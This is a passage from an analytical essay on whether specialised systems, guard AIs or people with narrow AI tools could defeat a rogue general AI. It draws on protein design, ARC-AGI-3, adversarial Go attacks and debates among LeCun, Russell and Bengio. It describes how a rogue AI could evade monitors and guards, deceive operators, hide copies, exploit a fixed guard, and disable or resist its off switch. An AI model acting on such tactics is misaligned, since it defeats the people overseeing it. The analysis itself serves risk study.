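These results are better evidence about breadth than about adaptation speed. The algae repeatedly met the same two conditions over many generations and evolved to tolerate both. An animal that learns to find a new food within its lifetime is a closer parallel to an AI agent facing an unfamiliar task. Still, the ecological evidence doesn't support the idea that competition always favours specialists. Whether it does depends on how often the environment changes, as with chips.

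### Proteins and laundry

The main practical example in the case for specialisation is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would not match a specialist at folding proteins, unless it developed specialised parts of its own. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said that the models that work well for proteins are specialised, although there was hope of more generic ones in the future.

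In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. People use the same models for writing and programming, so this is a fairly direct test of the argument.

In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then worked out amino-acid sequences for those shapes and helped choose which candidates to test, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. The developers of RFdiffusion, a specialist model for designing protein shapes, reported 19% in their original paper.

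RFdiffusion designs only the shape too, and its developers also used other models to supply sequences and screen the results. The comparison is therefore mostly about shape design, although the two experiments used partly different targets. More than half of GPT-6.2's 35 successes were for a single target, and another target had only one, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

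If the two rates are roughly comparable, the specialist's advantage is about 1.7. In the break-even model, with a 12-month retooling time and a generalist that starts at once, a specialist with that advantage would need about 28 months between changes to be worth having.

In the second experiment the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies, which is easier than inventing a protein that binds to a target. 凤凰网 reports that 70% of 182 new versions of the binding loops in nanobodies (small antibodies) attached to the target, and 66% of 272 redesigned fragments of antibodies used as medicines still did.

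OpenAI also compared its models with specialist systems on computer benmarks. In a test of designing a protein around a required piece of structure, an unreleased model succeeded on 43.7% of designs, compared with 27.8% for the specialist RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. But on predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, GPT-6.2 scored 93% and the specialist DiffDock-L scored 50%, according to oaoage. Some of the benchmark answers may have been in the models' training data.

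The GPT-6 models remain weak at predicting a protein's whole shape from its sequence, the task AlphaFold was built for, so Goldfeder and his co-authors are still right about protein folding. A general model has, however, matched or passed some specialist systems at protein design within a year of their paper. They could reply that the model must have developed specialised parts inside, but they could say the same of almost any success by a general model, so the reply gives defenders little guidance about what to expect.

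### Unfamiliar games

The models' training data included a great deal about protein design, so a better test of how quickly they adapt is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. According to ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, there are 135 games, most of which are not public. In each game, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a few permitted actions, with no explanation of the rules, the goal or what the squares represent.

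The score compares the number of actions the AI takes on each level with the number people needed the first time they played. A score of 100% means the AI completed every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline. People can solve all the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.51%, and by July the record was only 7.78%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, The Decoder reported, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September. With different software around it, Astra scored 99.9%. Figures from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, show the same kind of gap between later models' scores with different software.

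| Model | Score with standard software | Best official score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The difference is mostly in memory. With the standard software, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's version keeps the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how these two changes tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6.

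Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected that Astra's top score was due to its harness, the software surrounding the model. The objection is fair if the aim is to compare models under equal conditions. It matters much less for an AI takeover, because an AI agent would presumably use the best memory software it could get, and OpenAI's customers can already use this kind.

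Astra also learned efficiently by human standards. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It worked out the rules of each game, wrote them down in its own shorthand and used them to plan. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000. ARC Prize has two hidden sets of games, so this was probably a few hundred dollars per game. Under the standard software, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum lowered the cost from $48,000 to $26,000, because it needed fewer moves.

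These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's statement, in his interview with Manyika, that developers have to train a large language model for every situation it may encounter. He was talking about a "pure" language model and accepted that some newer systems also search through possible answers. But the newer systems are the ones that matter for the takeover argument, and nobody trained them on the hidden games.

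Cheaper models have not shown the same ability. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%. Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6%, although it got 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an older test of static puzzles. So a model can be good at unfamiliar puzzles and still be almost unable to learn an unfamiliar game by playing it.

### Learning without retraining

An AI system can learn after deployment in two main ways. Its owners can train it further, which changes its weights and takes time and computing power. OpenAI Five relied on this method, and retraining it from scratch took two months. The system can also keep what it learns in its working memory and in files, without changing its weights. Most of the best results on ARC-AGI-3 come from this second method.

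Zeng and colleagues had general models write the rules of each game as a computer program. The models checked the program against what had happened so far, corrected it, and used it to plan their next moves. Without any change to its weights, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 95.4% on the public games. A few of those points come from counting the better of two attempts at the harder games and from testing on games that developers could study beforehand.

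This kind of learning does not need a large data centre. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an open-source model on a single graphics card, with no internet connection and a limit of nine hours. His agents tried short sequences of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, ideas they had ruled out, and reusable scripts. They scored 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3. He partly specialised the general model to fit it onto limited hardware, removing some of its specialised internal parts and storing the others at lower precision.

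For these games, the learning time A is hours at most. Files are also easy to copy, so what one copy of an agent learns could reach thousands of others almost immediately. People teach each other much more slowly, and an army that discovers a countermeasure still has to train its other units to use it.

AI may well take longer to learn in a real conflict than in these games. The games wait for the player's next move, and a mistake does little harm. They give accurate feedback, and their designers made sure that people could solve them. An opponent would hide information, give false feedback and punish experiments. Some skills may also need so much practice that a set of notes can't replace it. The games test novelty without an adversary, whereas the Dota 2 program faced adversaries in a game it had practised for months. There is much less evidence that AI can learn quickly when it faces novelty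 and an adversary at once.

### Agents that build specialists

A general AI agent can use existing specialist tools, as GPT-6.2 did for amino-acid sequences, or write new ones, so it does not have to do every task itself. The programs that Zeng's models wrote for each game were small specialist systems, and so were the SAT programs that an AI coding agent wrote for Green and colleagues. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that an earlier OpenAI model could reproduce published AI tools for biology and carry out multi-step protein-design work.

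A general agent's ability to build specialists weakens the contrast on which the whole argument rests. The agent can start on a new task at once, at a generalist's pace, while it builds a specialist to take over. Suppose a generalist produces 1 unit of work a month, and a specialist takes one month to build and then produces 10 units a month. If the task changes every three months, a pure generalist produces 3 units per task, a specialist system that does no work until the specialist is ready produces 20, and an agent that does both produces 21. If the task changes every two weeks, the specialist is never ready in time, and the agent produces as much as the pure generalist. The agent never does worse than either, provided that it has enough computing power to work and build at the same time.

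LeCun's claim that specialised machines always beat general ones could therefore be true of every task without helping the defenders, because a general AI might control the specialised machines. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, building the strongest specialists and combining them into larger systems. They want people to engineer the coordination, but a general agent could do much of it itself and could replace a specialist when the task changed.

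Defenders with access to a similar agent could do the same. If it let them retool as fast as the attacker could learn, no conditions would favour a generalist, as in the formula when L equals A. Any advantage the attacker had would then come from a better agent, more computing power or more freedom to act, rather than from generality itself.

Building tools quickly also works best for software. An agent can write a program in an hour and run it on any suitable computer. But it cannot manufacture a chip or a drone without a factory, and it needs a laboratory to find out whether a protein works. Most factories and laboratories belong to people who could refuse to fill its orders if they knew the orders came from an AI.

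## Whether a machine built only to stop a rogue AI would beat it

Yann LeCun has suggested building one machine, a guard, whose only job is to destroy a rogue AI. This defence would not require people to match a general AI agent in every domain.

LeCun first proposed such a machine in a Facebook post enclosed in tags reading "not being really serious". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, reproduced the post in full. LeCun wrote that people could already buy a $30 toy that would beat them at chess, while nobody knew how to build an artificial general intelligence. If someone did build a malevolent one, he argued, other people could build a narrow AI whose "only expertise and purpose" was to destroy it. He claimed that the narrow AI would win given the same computing resources, because it would put them all into the fight while its opponent also had to use some of its resources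 to take over the world. Muehlhauser assumed that the joke tags covered this idea and replied only to LeCun's other remarks.

In the 2019 debate, LeCun again said that a machine designed solely to neutralise an evil superintelligent one "will win every time" if it has similar computing resources, arguing that specialised machines always beat general ones. He saw such a machine as a last resort, since he expected designers to build in safeguards and to correct a machine's objectives when they caused trouble. In a January 2024 interview with TIME, he gave a different reason for confidence: "smarter, good AIs" would take down badly behaved ones. A smarter AI might well win, but that would be because it was more capable, and it would not need to be specialised.

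### Equal resources and divided effort

LeCun's condition is that the two machines have similar resources, but the rogue AI may have fewer. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the think tank RAND, considers a similar guard called a "hunter/killer AI". Vermeer points out that a rogue AI might have to gather computing power from many scattered devices and fight their defences to get it, while the guard could have whole data centres to itself. That would help the defenders a great deal, unless the rogue AI started so far ahead in ability that more computers could not make up the difference.

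The rogue AI's effort is less divided than it looks, because some of the work of taking over also protects it. Suppose each side has 100 units of computing power, and the rogue AI uses 60 to take over and 40 to protect itself. The guard can use all 100 to stop it, which gives the guard a 2.5-to-1 advantage before counting any benefit from specialisation. But every computer the rogue AI captures brings it closer to control and also gives it another place to survive. If half of the 60 units protect it in this way, it is using 70 units for protection, and the guard's advantage falls to about 1.4 to 1.

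An example the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave in the 2019 debate suggests that such an overlap would be common. He described a simple mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best policy is to press the button. Russell was arguing that a machine can behave dangerously without a built-in drive for power or survival. His example also shows that protecting itself can be part of a machine's work, so the two need not compete for resources. LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of coffee, but controlling humanity's future is a continuing task, so a machine doing it would still have a reason to protect itself.

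A guard with one purpose may also have to divide its effort. An attacker needs only one gap in the defences, which *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* calls the "many-to-one" problem, and a rogue AI has a similar advantage if a single surviving copy is enough. If that copy could be on any of ten networks, a guard that searches them all at once has 10 units for each, while the rogue AI can use its 40 units to protect the copy. The guard would have to be more than four times as efficient to win there. However, a copy that is only hiding is not taking over anything, and it may reveal its location once it starts to act.

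### The virus comparison

LeCun also argued that even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack because it depends on hardware and energy, and that the attacker need not be intelligent. He gave the example of a virus, which is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.

He is right that intelligence does not make anything invulnerable. But the viruses that kill people evolved by reproducing countless times in human or animal cells, whereas the machine would have to be designed in advance for an unfamiliar opponent. The features of cells that viruses exploit also change very little during a person's lifetime, so a rogue AI that could rewrite its own software would be a much less stable target than a human body. Even so, most viruses cannot infect people, and people eradicated smallpox by working out how it spread and vaccinating against it.

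Vermeer discusses a software version of the idea, which he calls "digital vermin". These programs would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed, without needing to understand its plans. He concludes that they would still have to modify themselves to spread to new systems and evade countermeasures, and that a sufficiently capable AI might wipe them out anyway. A simple attacker may therefore be enough if it succeeds before its target can respond. In a longer contest it would need to adapt quickly, which is the ability that the takeover argument attributes to general AI.

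### One purpose, many skills

In 2016, LeCun described a guard with only one purpose and only one expertise, but a system can have a single purpose and still need many kinds of expertise. A chess program has one of each because its opponent can only make legal moves. A detective looking for one fugitive has a narrow purpose but may need to interview witnesses, follow money, recognise forged papers and guess where a frightened person would go.

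Stopping a rogue AI looks more like the detective's job. The guard would have to recognise the AI among ordinary programs and follow it when it moved. If the AI could not defeat the guard's software, it might persuade the guard's operators that the alarm was false, or pay somebody to run a copy on a machine the guard could not reach. A guard that could analyse only network traffic would not detect either tactic. Its owners could add a specialist system for each new method, but they would again have to retool faster than the methods changed.

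Vermeer introduces the hunter/killer AI as a kind of tool AI, meaning a narrow model with little or no freedom to act independently. But he also says that it must be able to establish itself on new systems and defeat an adaptable adversary, and he doubts that it could do this without the independence its opponent has. The system he describes is close to a general AI agent with a single assignment.

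Such a guard might still win. It could have more computers, better network access, help from governments and specialist tools prepared beforehand. But LeCun's stated reason would no longer explain its win, because both machines would be general.

A specialist system could more plausibly stop a rogue AI if the AI can act only by sending requests through one channel, because the system can then inspect each request and block the dangerous ones.

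### A weak Go program that beats a strong one

Nobody has tested a machine built only to stop a rogue AI. The closest experiments come from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

Each attacker started from a randomly initialised network and played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. While planning, it could query KataGo's neural network for the move KataGo would play in any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker began to win.

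One attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead), and its training took 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. After the researchers prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

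So the researchers trained another attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training budget. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions before each move. Amateur Go players can beat the attacker, yet it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at that setting. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

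The result supports part of LeCun's claim, because it shows that a dedicated opponent can beat its target nearly every time even if it is far weaker overall and needs much less compute to train. The result is weaker evidence that specialists beat generalists, because KataGo is a specialist too, and both programs can only play Go.

People could copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the method against several more Go programs.

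The attacker did much worse against unfamiliar opponents. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People have beaten both with the same idea. The specialist discovered the weakness, but human players, who learn more generally, were better at exploiting it in other programs.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions containing these rings. By May 2023 the original attacker hardly ever won, even when KataGo did very little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, with about half as much computing power as the first time. It then used a variation of the same trick to win 47% of its games against the new KataGo, which was searching 4,096 positions per move.

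*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was to train later versions of KataGo on many more ring positions. The second was to run nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving, and the third was to build a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. Newly trained attackers overcame all three defences. The table gives their win rates when the defending program examined 65,536 positions per move. The December 2023 figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

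| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 27% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. After the nine rounds, for example, the defender could beat all the earlier attackers. The researchers then trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defender. This attacker won 81% of its games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the defender examined 4,096.

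In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender to resist them. The defender still lost in the end because the attacker kept training after the defender had stopped. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender might do better if it kept updating itself during play.

If the rogue AI stays fixed while the guard practises against it, the guard has the advantage that the attackers had against KataGo. If the defenders instead deploy a fixed guard, and the rogue AI obtains a copy or can test it repeatedly, the rogue AI has that advantage. It could then defeat a guard that was superhuman at its job by finding one mistake the guard reliably makes.

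Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, raised a related problem in the 2019 debate. LeCun had suggested using powerful AI systems to set the objectives of other powerful AI systems. He compared this to a training method in which one network produces imitations, such as fake photographs, and a second network, the judge, tries to tell them from real ones. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed, the other network ends up producing a single kind of output that passes.

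### Preparing for an unknown opponent

Defenders might have a good practice target if the rogue AI came from a known company. The company would probably still have the model's weights and could run copies in isolation while it trained a guard against them. Wang's team did not use KataGo's weights, and training their ring attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, which a thousand of the same graphics chips could complete in a little over two days if the work divided perfectly. Training a guard against a frontier model would take far more computation per attempt. The results would also be harder to judge than those of a Go game, which has a clear winner, because a successful deception may go unnoticed for months.

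A stored copy would also lack whatever the rogue AI had learned since it escaped, including its notes, new tools and any changes to itself. The attacker's poor results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that a narrow guard could lose most of its advantage against a related but different AI. A guard that learned more generally might adapt, as the human players did.

Defenders may not know at first that they are fighting an AI. Even retooling within hours would not help them if they did not know what to build. In a crisis exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack, and one of their key needs was to work out who was responsible. RAND did not tell them until the second turn, set about a week later, that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents with unknown motives.

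A guard built in advance would therefore have to work against many possible rogue AIs. It could watch for things most of them would need, such as large amounts of computing power, since these needs change less than any one system's tactics. The KataGo results give little reason to expect it to do as well as a guard trained against its actual opponent.

### An armed guard with the wrong goals

In the 2019 debate, the neuroscientist Tony Zador, LeCun's co-author on a recent article against fears of an AI takeover, proposed a physical version of the guard. People could build "protector robots" whose only goal was to stop other robots from killing humans, and arm them at least as well as the robots they opposed. He thought this would make violence a worse strategy for the coffee robot, which would risk retaliation. So a guard might succeed without fighting if the rogue AI expected to lose.

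Zador added that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation would have other ways to stay on, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was also something to avoid. He called Zador's solution "frankly terrifying" and joked that America's National Rifle Association would approve. Bengio took Russell to mean that the protector robots might leave people worse off, since they would carry weapons and could have the wrong goals.

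LeCun answered that the defensive systems would resemble police, not an army, and would have authority only over AI systems. He also thought machines would be easier to control than people, because we can change a machine's objectives directly.

Limiting the guard's authority would reduce the danger, but the limit would be hard to apply. A rogue AI could be running on computers that a hospital needs, so shutting them down might harm patients even if the guard were allowed to act only on software. Some people might also be helping the AI, knowingly or not. And a guard with the wrong goals might ignore the limit.

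TIME's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which good AIs would not have if anyone could download a powerful model. LeCun replied that in the United States police have a legal monopoly although many people own powerful weapons. This shows that policing can work without a complete monopoly, but not that the good AIs would be stronger. LeCun's case for that relied on well-intentioned developers staying ahead. Bengio was less confident, and wrote in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that people could know how to build safe superintelligent AI without knowing how to stop others from building dangerous ones.

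A guard AI with narrow skills would be fairly safe because it could do little outside its task. Broad skills would make it more useful against an adaptable opponent, but also more dangerous if its goals were wrong. Vermeer suspects that a guard AI strong enough to win may be impossible to keep under human control. In discussing digital vermin, he notes that even an off switch carries a risk, because the rogue AI might find and use it.

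Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, expects that good AIs would often fail to stop bad ones, partly because people would not trust them enough. He thinks one of the few remedies that might work is a friendly AI that is not corrigible, meaning people could not reliably correct it or shut it down. This would prevent a rogue AI from using the friendly AI's off switch, but it would also leave people unable to use it if the friendly AI's goals turned out to be wrong.

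Bengio now favours a guard that does not pursue goals. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he proposed "Scientist AI", a system that tries to understand the world and can monitor AI agents without being one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how it would estimate the harm from each action an agent proposed and block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. This is a much narrower job than hunting an escaped AI, and developers could let the monitor practise on the agent before release. The paper leaves open whether the monitor would be enough if the agent hid its goals. The monitor could block only the actions that passed through it, so it could not stop an AI already running elsewhere.

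## Whether people with narrow AI tools can match an AI that plans

Defenders may not need a machine that can defeat a rogue AI by itself. They could make the large decisions themselves and use AI for the work that follows, such as writing software, looking for intruders or designing equipment. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that an AI would probably have no decisive advantage over people who worked this way.

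### Two hypotheses about losing control

Barak and Edelman compare people aided by short-term AI with a long-term AI, which could use short-term AI as well. They expect people to use every tool they have, including AI, so they think the common picture of a takeover as a chess match between an AI and unaided humans is wrong.

They define a short-term goal as one whose result people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a piece of software or a game of chess. A long-term goal, such as taking over the world or raising a country's income over a generation, requires planning over long periods and around many other people, and nobody can be confident in the strategy until someone has carried it out. AI with short-term goals can still act without supervision, and their examples include driving cars and trading shares.

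They argue that a loss of control depends on two hypotheses:

1. There will be a powerful AI with long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

They accept the first claim for the sake of argument and dispute the second. If the second is false, people can do without long-term AI and still have tools about as good as the attacker's. The attacker would then have to be stronger than people with those tools, which is much harder than being stronger than people are today.

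One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one long-range scheme that people cannot match, so defending the essay's thesis would require showing that every such scheme fails. An attacker that can choose its domain has the same advantage. The objection is a fair criticism of the essay's title, but the text presents its claims only as more likely true than false.

### How far ahead intelligence helps

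Barak and Edelman doubt the second hypothesis mainly because they think extra intelligence helps less as the planning horizon grows. They compare planning to weather forecasting. A sophisticated model easily beats a simple rule over a few days, but its errors grow until it does no better than the long-run average for the season. They expect economies and politics to be similarly hard to predict far ahead, because so many people affect each other. If they are right, a much more intelligent planner would have a large advantage when planning weeks ahead but only a small one when planning decades ahead.

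If a forecaster's error doubles every month, someone whose initial error is a tenth as large can forecast 3.3 months further ahead with the same accuracy. Even a hundredfold advantage gives less than seven extra months. That would be almost useless for planning the next 50 years, but it could decide a conflict that lasted one year.

An AI with a long-term goal also does not need a detailed long-term plan. It could choose a sensible next step, see what happened and plan again, as people do. Small advantages would compound. If one side gained 1% more than the other from each week's decisions, its position relative to the other would improve by a factor of 2.8 over two years, even if it never predicted anything more than a week ahead. Barak and Edelman could reply that short-term AI would improve people's weekly decisions too. The attacker's advantage would then depend on having better AI or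 acting on its advice more quickly.

They also argue that it is hard to train an AI on long tasks. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries actions and receives a reward for good results. If the reward comes only after a long series of steps, and any step may lead to a dead end, the AI rarely gets a reward to learn from. With a 1% risk of a dead end at each step, it reaches the end of a 100-step task 37% of the time and the end of a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and see no reason why those systems would all develop the same long-term goal. This argument does not rule out an AI that learns useful skills on short tasks and combines them on a long one.

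### What Swedish test scores can show

Barak and Edelman support the claim about diminishing returns with Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. Barak and Edelman think long-range decisions matter most for politicians and chief executives.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
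| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

One argument is that if leading a large organisation depended mainly on quick thinking, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above average. The heads of large firms score lower than doctors but earn three times as much.

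One problem is that a job's average score depends on how people get the job. Medical schools select students largely by their grades, but companies don't select chief executives by exam. The table also shows higher scores among the heads of larger firms. This could be because ability matters more when more is at stake, but it could equally be because large firms have a better choice of candidates.

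More fundamentally, the scores cannot show whether an ability has diminishing returns or is merely one of many requirements. Suppose boards judge candidates on 16 independent, equally important traits, including the ability the army tests, and appoint the best one in a thousand. Their appointees would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean for overall suitability but only 0.84 for each trait, which is almost exactly the figure for heads of large Swedish firms. Yet returns do not diminish in this example, because each extra point of ability is worth as much as the last.

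To match those executives under the same assumptions, an AI that was average in the other 15 traits would need an ability score more than 13 standard deviations above the human mean. Nobody knows what such a score would mean, since the differences between Swedish conscripts are tiny compared with the possible differences between people and machines. An AI may also have advantages the army did not test, such as running thousands of copies of itself, but it may lack things human leaders depend on, such as legal authority and personal loyalty. The Swedish data are therefore weak evidence about how well a far more able machine would plan, although they are good evidence that ability alone does not make people leaders.

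### The AI adviser and the AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman also imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. It could explain the recommendation in terms people understand, and they could check later whether market share rose. An AI chief executive would follow a strategy with no short explanation, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen based on an enormous number of possible continuations. The firm would have to trust the AI for years before finding out whether the strategy worked.

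They see little evidence that strategies of this second kind would beat simpler ones in an unpredictable world, and they doubt that a sensible board would follow one blindly. The point about boards matters less for a takeover, because a rogue AI would not need a board's approval and people could not vote it out.

They also argue that people may be able to extract powerful short-term modules from a long-term system and use them safely. Their example is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and other games. Some of its components inspired improvements to Stockfish, a rival chess program. This shows that engineers can copy ideas from a published system. Extracting a working module from a hostile AI would be harder, because defenders would need access to its weights and a way to tell whether the module was safe.

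More promisingly, they point out that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. It took people thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but universities now teach it to undergraduates. Defenders could therefore use ideas they would never have had themselves. Checking works well for software with a mathematical proof of security, but not for a political strategy whose results will take years to appear.

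### Short-term AI can be general

Whether an AI has short-term or long-term goals is a separate question from whether it is specialist or general. A program that manages a reservoir's water over 30 years has a long-term goal but does only one kind of work. A language model that writes a poem and then repairs a database has only short-term goals but can do many kinds of work. Barak and Edelman's argument does not require people's tools to be narrow, and one of their own examples of a system with a short-term objective is GPT-3, a general language model.

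So even if they are right, they have described how people might win with their own general AI that does only the jobs people give it, and have not shown that specialist systems would beat a general AI agent. The distinction between types of work is also less clear than they suggest. Another reader pointed out that Richard Hamilton's plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in geometry, took many years to succeed, while many politicians think mainly about the next election.

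### The cost of asking a person

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues against relying on AI that only advises people. He calls such systems "tool AIs" and calls systems that act on their own "agent AIs". His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much faster a process can become when only part of it is sped up. If a person's approval takes a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a person accounts for half of the delay in a share-trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed.

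Staying involved puts people at a greater disadvantage as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to prepare a response and a person takes ten minutes to approve it. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the total falls from 20 minutes to 11, while a rival with no approval step needs only one minute. People may also stop adding anything useful. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which teams of people and computers compete. At first, people chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 human mistakes often decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

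How much the delay for human approval matters in a conflict depends on how quickly a decision is needed. If defenders change their strategy once a month and take two days to approve the change, approval takes up less than 7% of the time. When a system has only a fraction of a second to block an intruder, Barak and Edelman would let short-term AI act alone. The delay does the most harm when a decision is too urgent for a long discussion but too serious to leave to a machine, such as whether to disconnect a country's banks from the internet.

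Requiring a person to approve decisions also does not guarantee that the person controls them. A chief executive who accepts every recommendation from an adviser has in practice let the adviser decide. Branwen notes that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and that its summary of a plan may omit the drawback that matters most to them.

Branwen also argues that acting makes an AI more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about each problem and which outside tools to use. Recordings of a robot arm moving at random might not include a single successful grip, so a system that only studied them could not learn to grip anything. A system that could try a movement, see the result and try again would improve. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose only to give advice, so an agent that has learned when acting helps should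 never be worse than a tool.

This is a strong argument about how to train AI, but it weakens Barak and Edelman's position less than it weakens a stricter one that forbids AI to act. An AI can learn by acting in training, and people can still limit the tasks it gets afterwards. Those limits may not last, though. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, an online comment, argues that anyone who can build safe general AI out of tools could probably build a misaligned agent with the same methods. That would make Barak and Edelman's first hypothesis more likely without establishing their second.

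### Learning strategy from too few examples

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), gives a different reason to doubt that narrow tools would be enough. He distinguishes training an AI system separately for each task, much as engineers had to work out how to apply electricity to each job, from training it to acquire general skills that it can apply to new tasks with little further training. His main example of the second approach is people, who can do mathematics and run companies even though our ancestors evolved without doing either.

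Ngo expects the first approach to work for many tasks with plenty of training data. But a system cannot run a large company a million times to learn how, because each attempt takes years and no two companies face the same conditions. He therefore expects AI to become good at such work by generalising from other tasks. The same would be true of a struggle for control of humanity's future, which would provide even less data than an ordinary war.

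If Ngo is right, defenders cannot count on having a specialist system for strategy. They would have to plan for themselves or ask a general AI for advice. But the attacking AI would have just as few examples to learn from, and Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-range planning would still apply to it.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, was more optimistic about specialised systems. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each do a bounded task and together can do almost anything. Some of the services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep expanding without any single system having goals of its own. For a large decision, some services could propose plans, others could criticise them, and people would choose. Drexler argued that a world prepared with such services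 need not be vulnerable even to a superintelligent agent with hostile goals. Branwen summarises him as expecting narrow tools to outcompete agents economically despite the benefits of agency.

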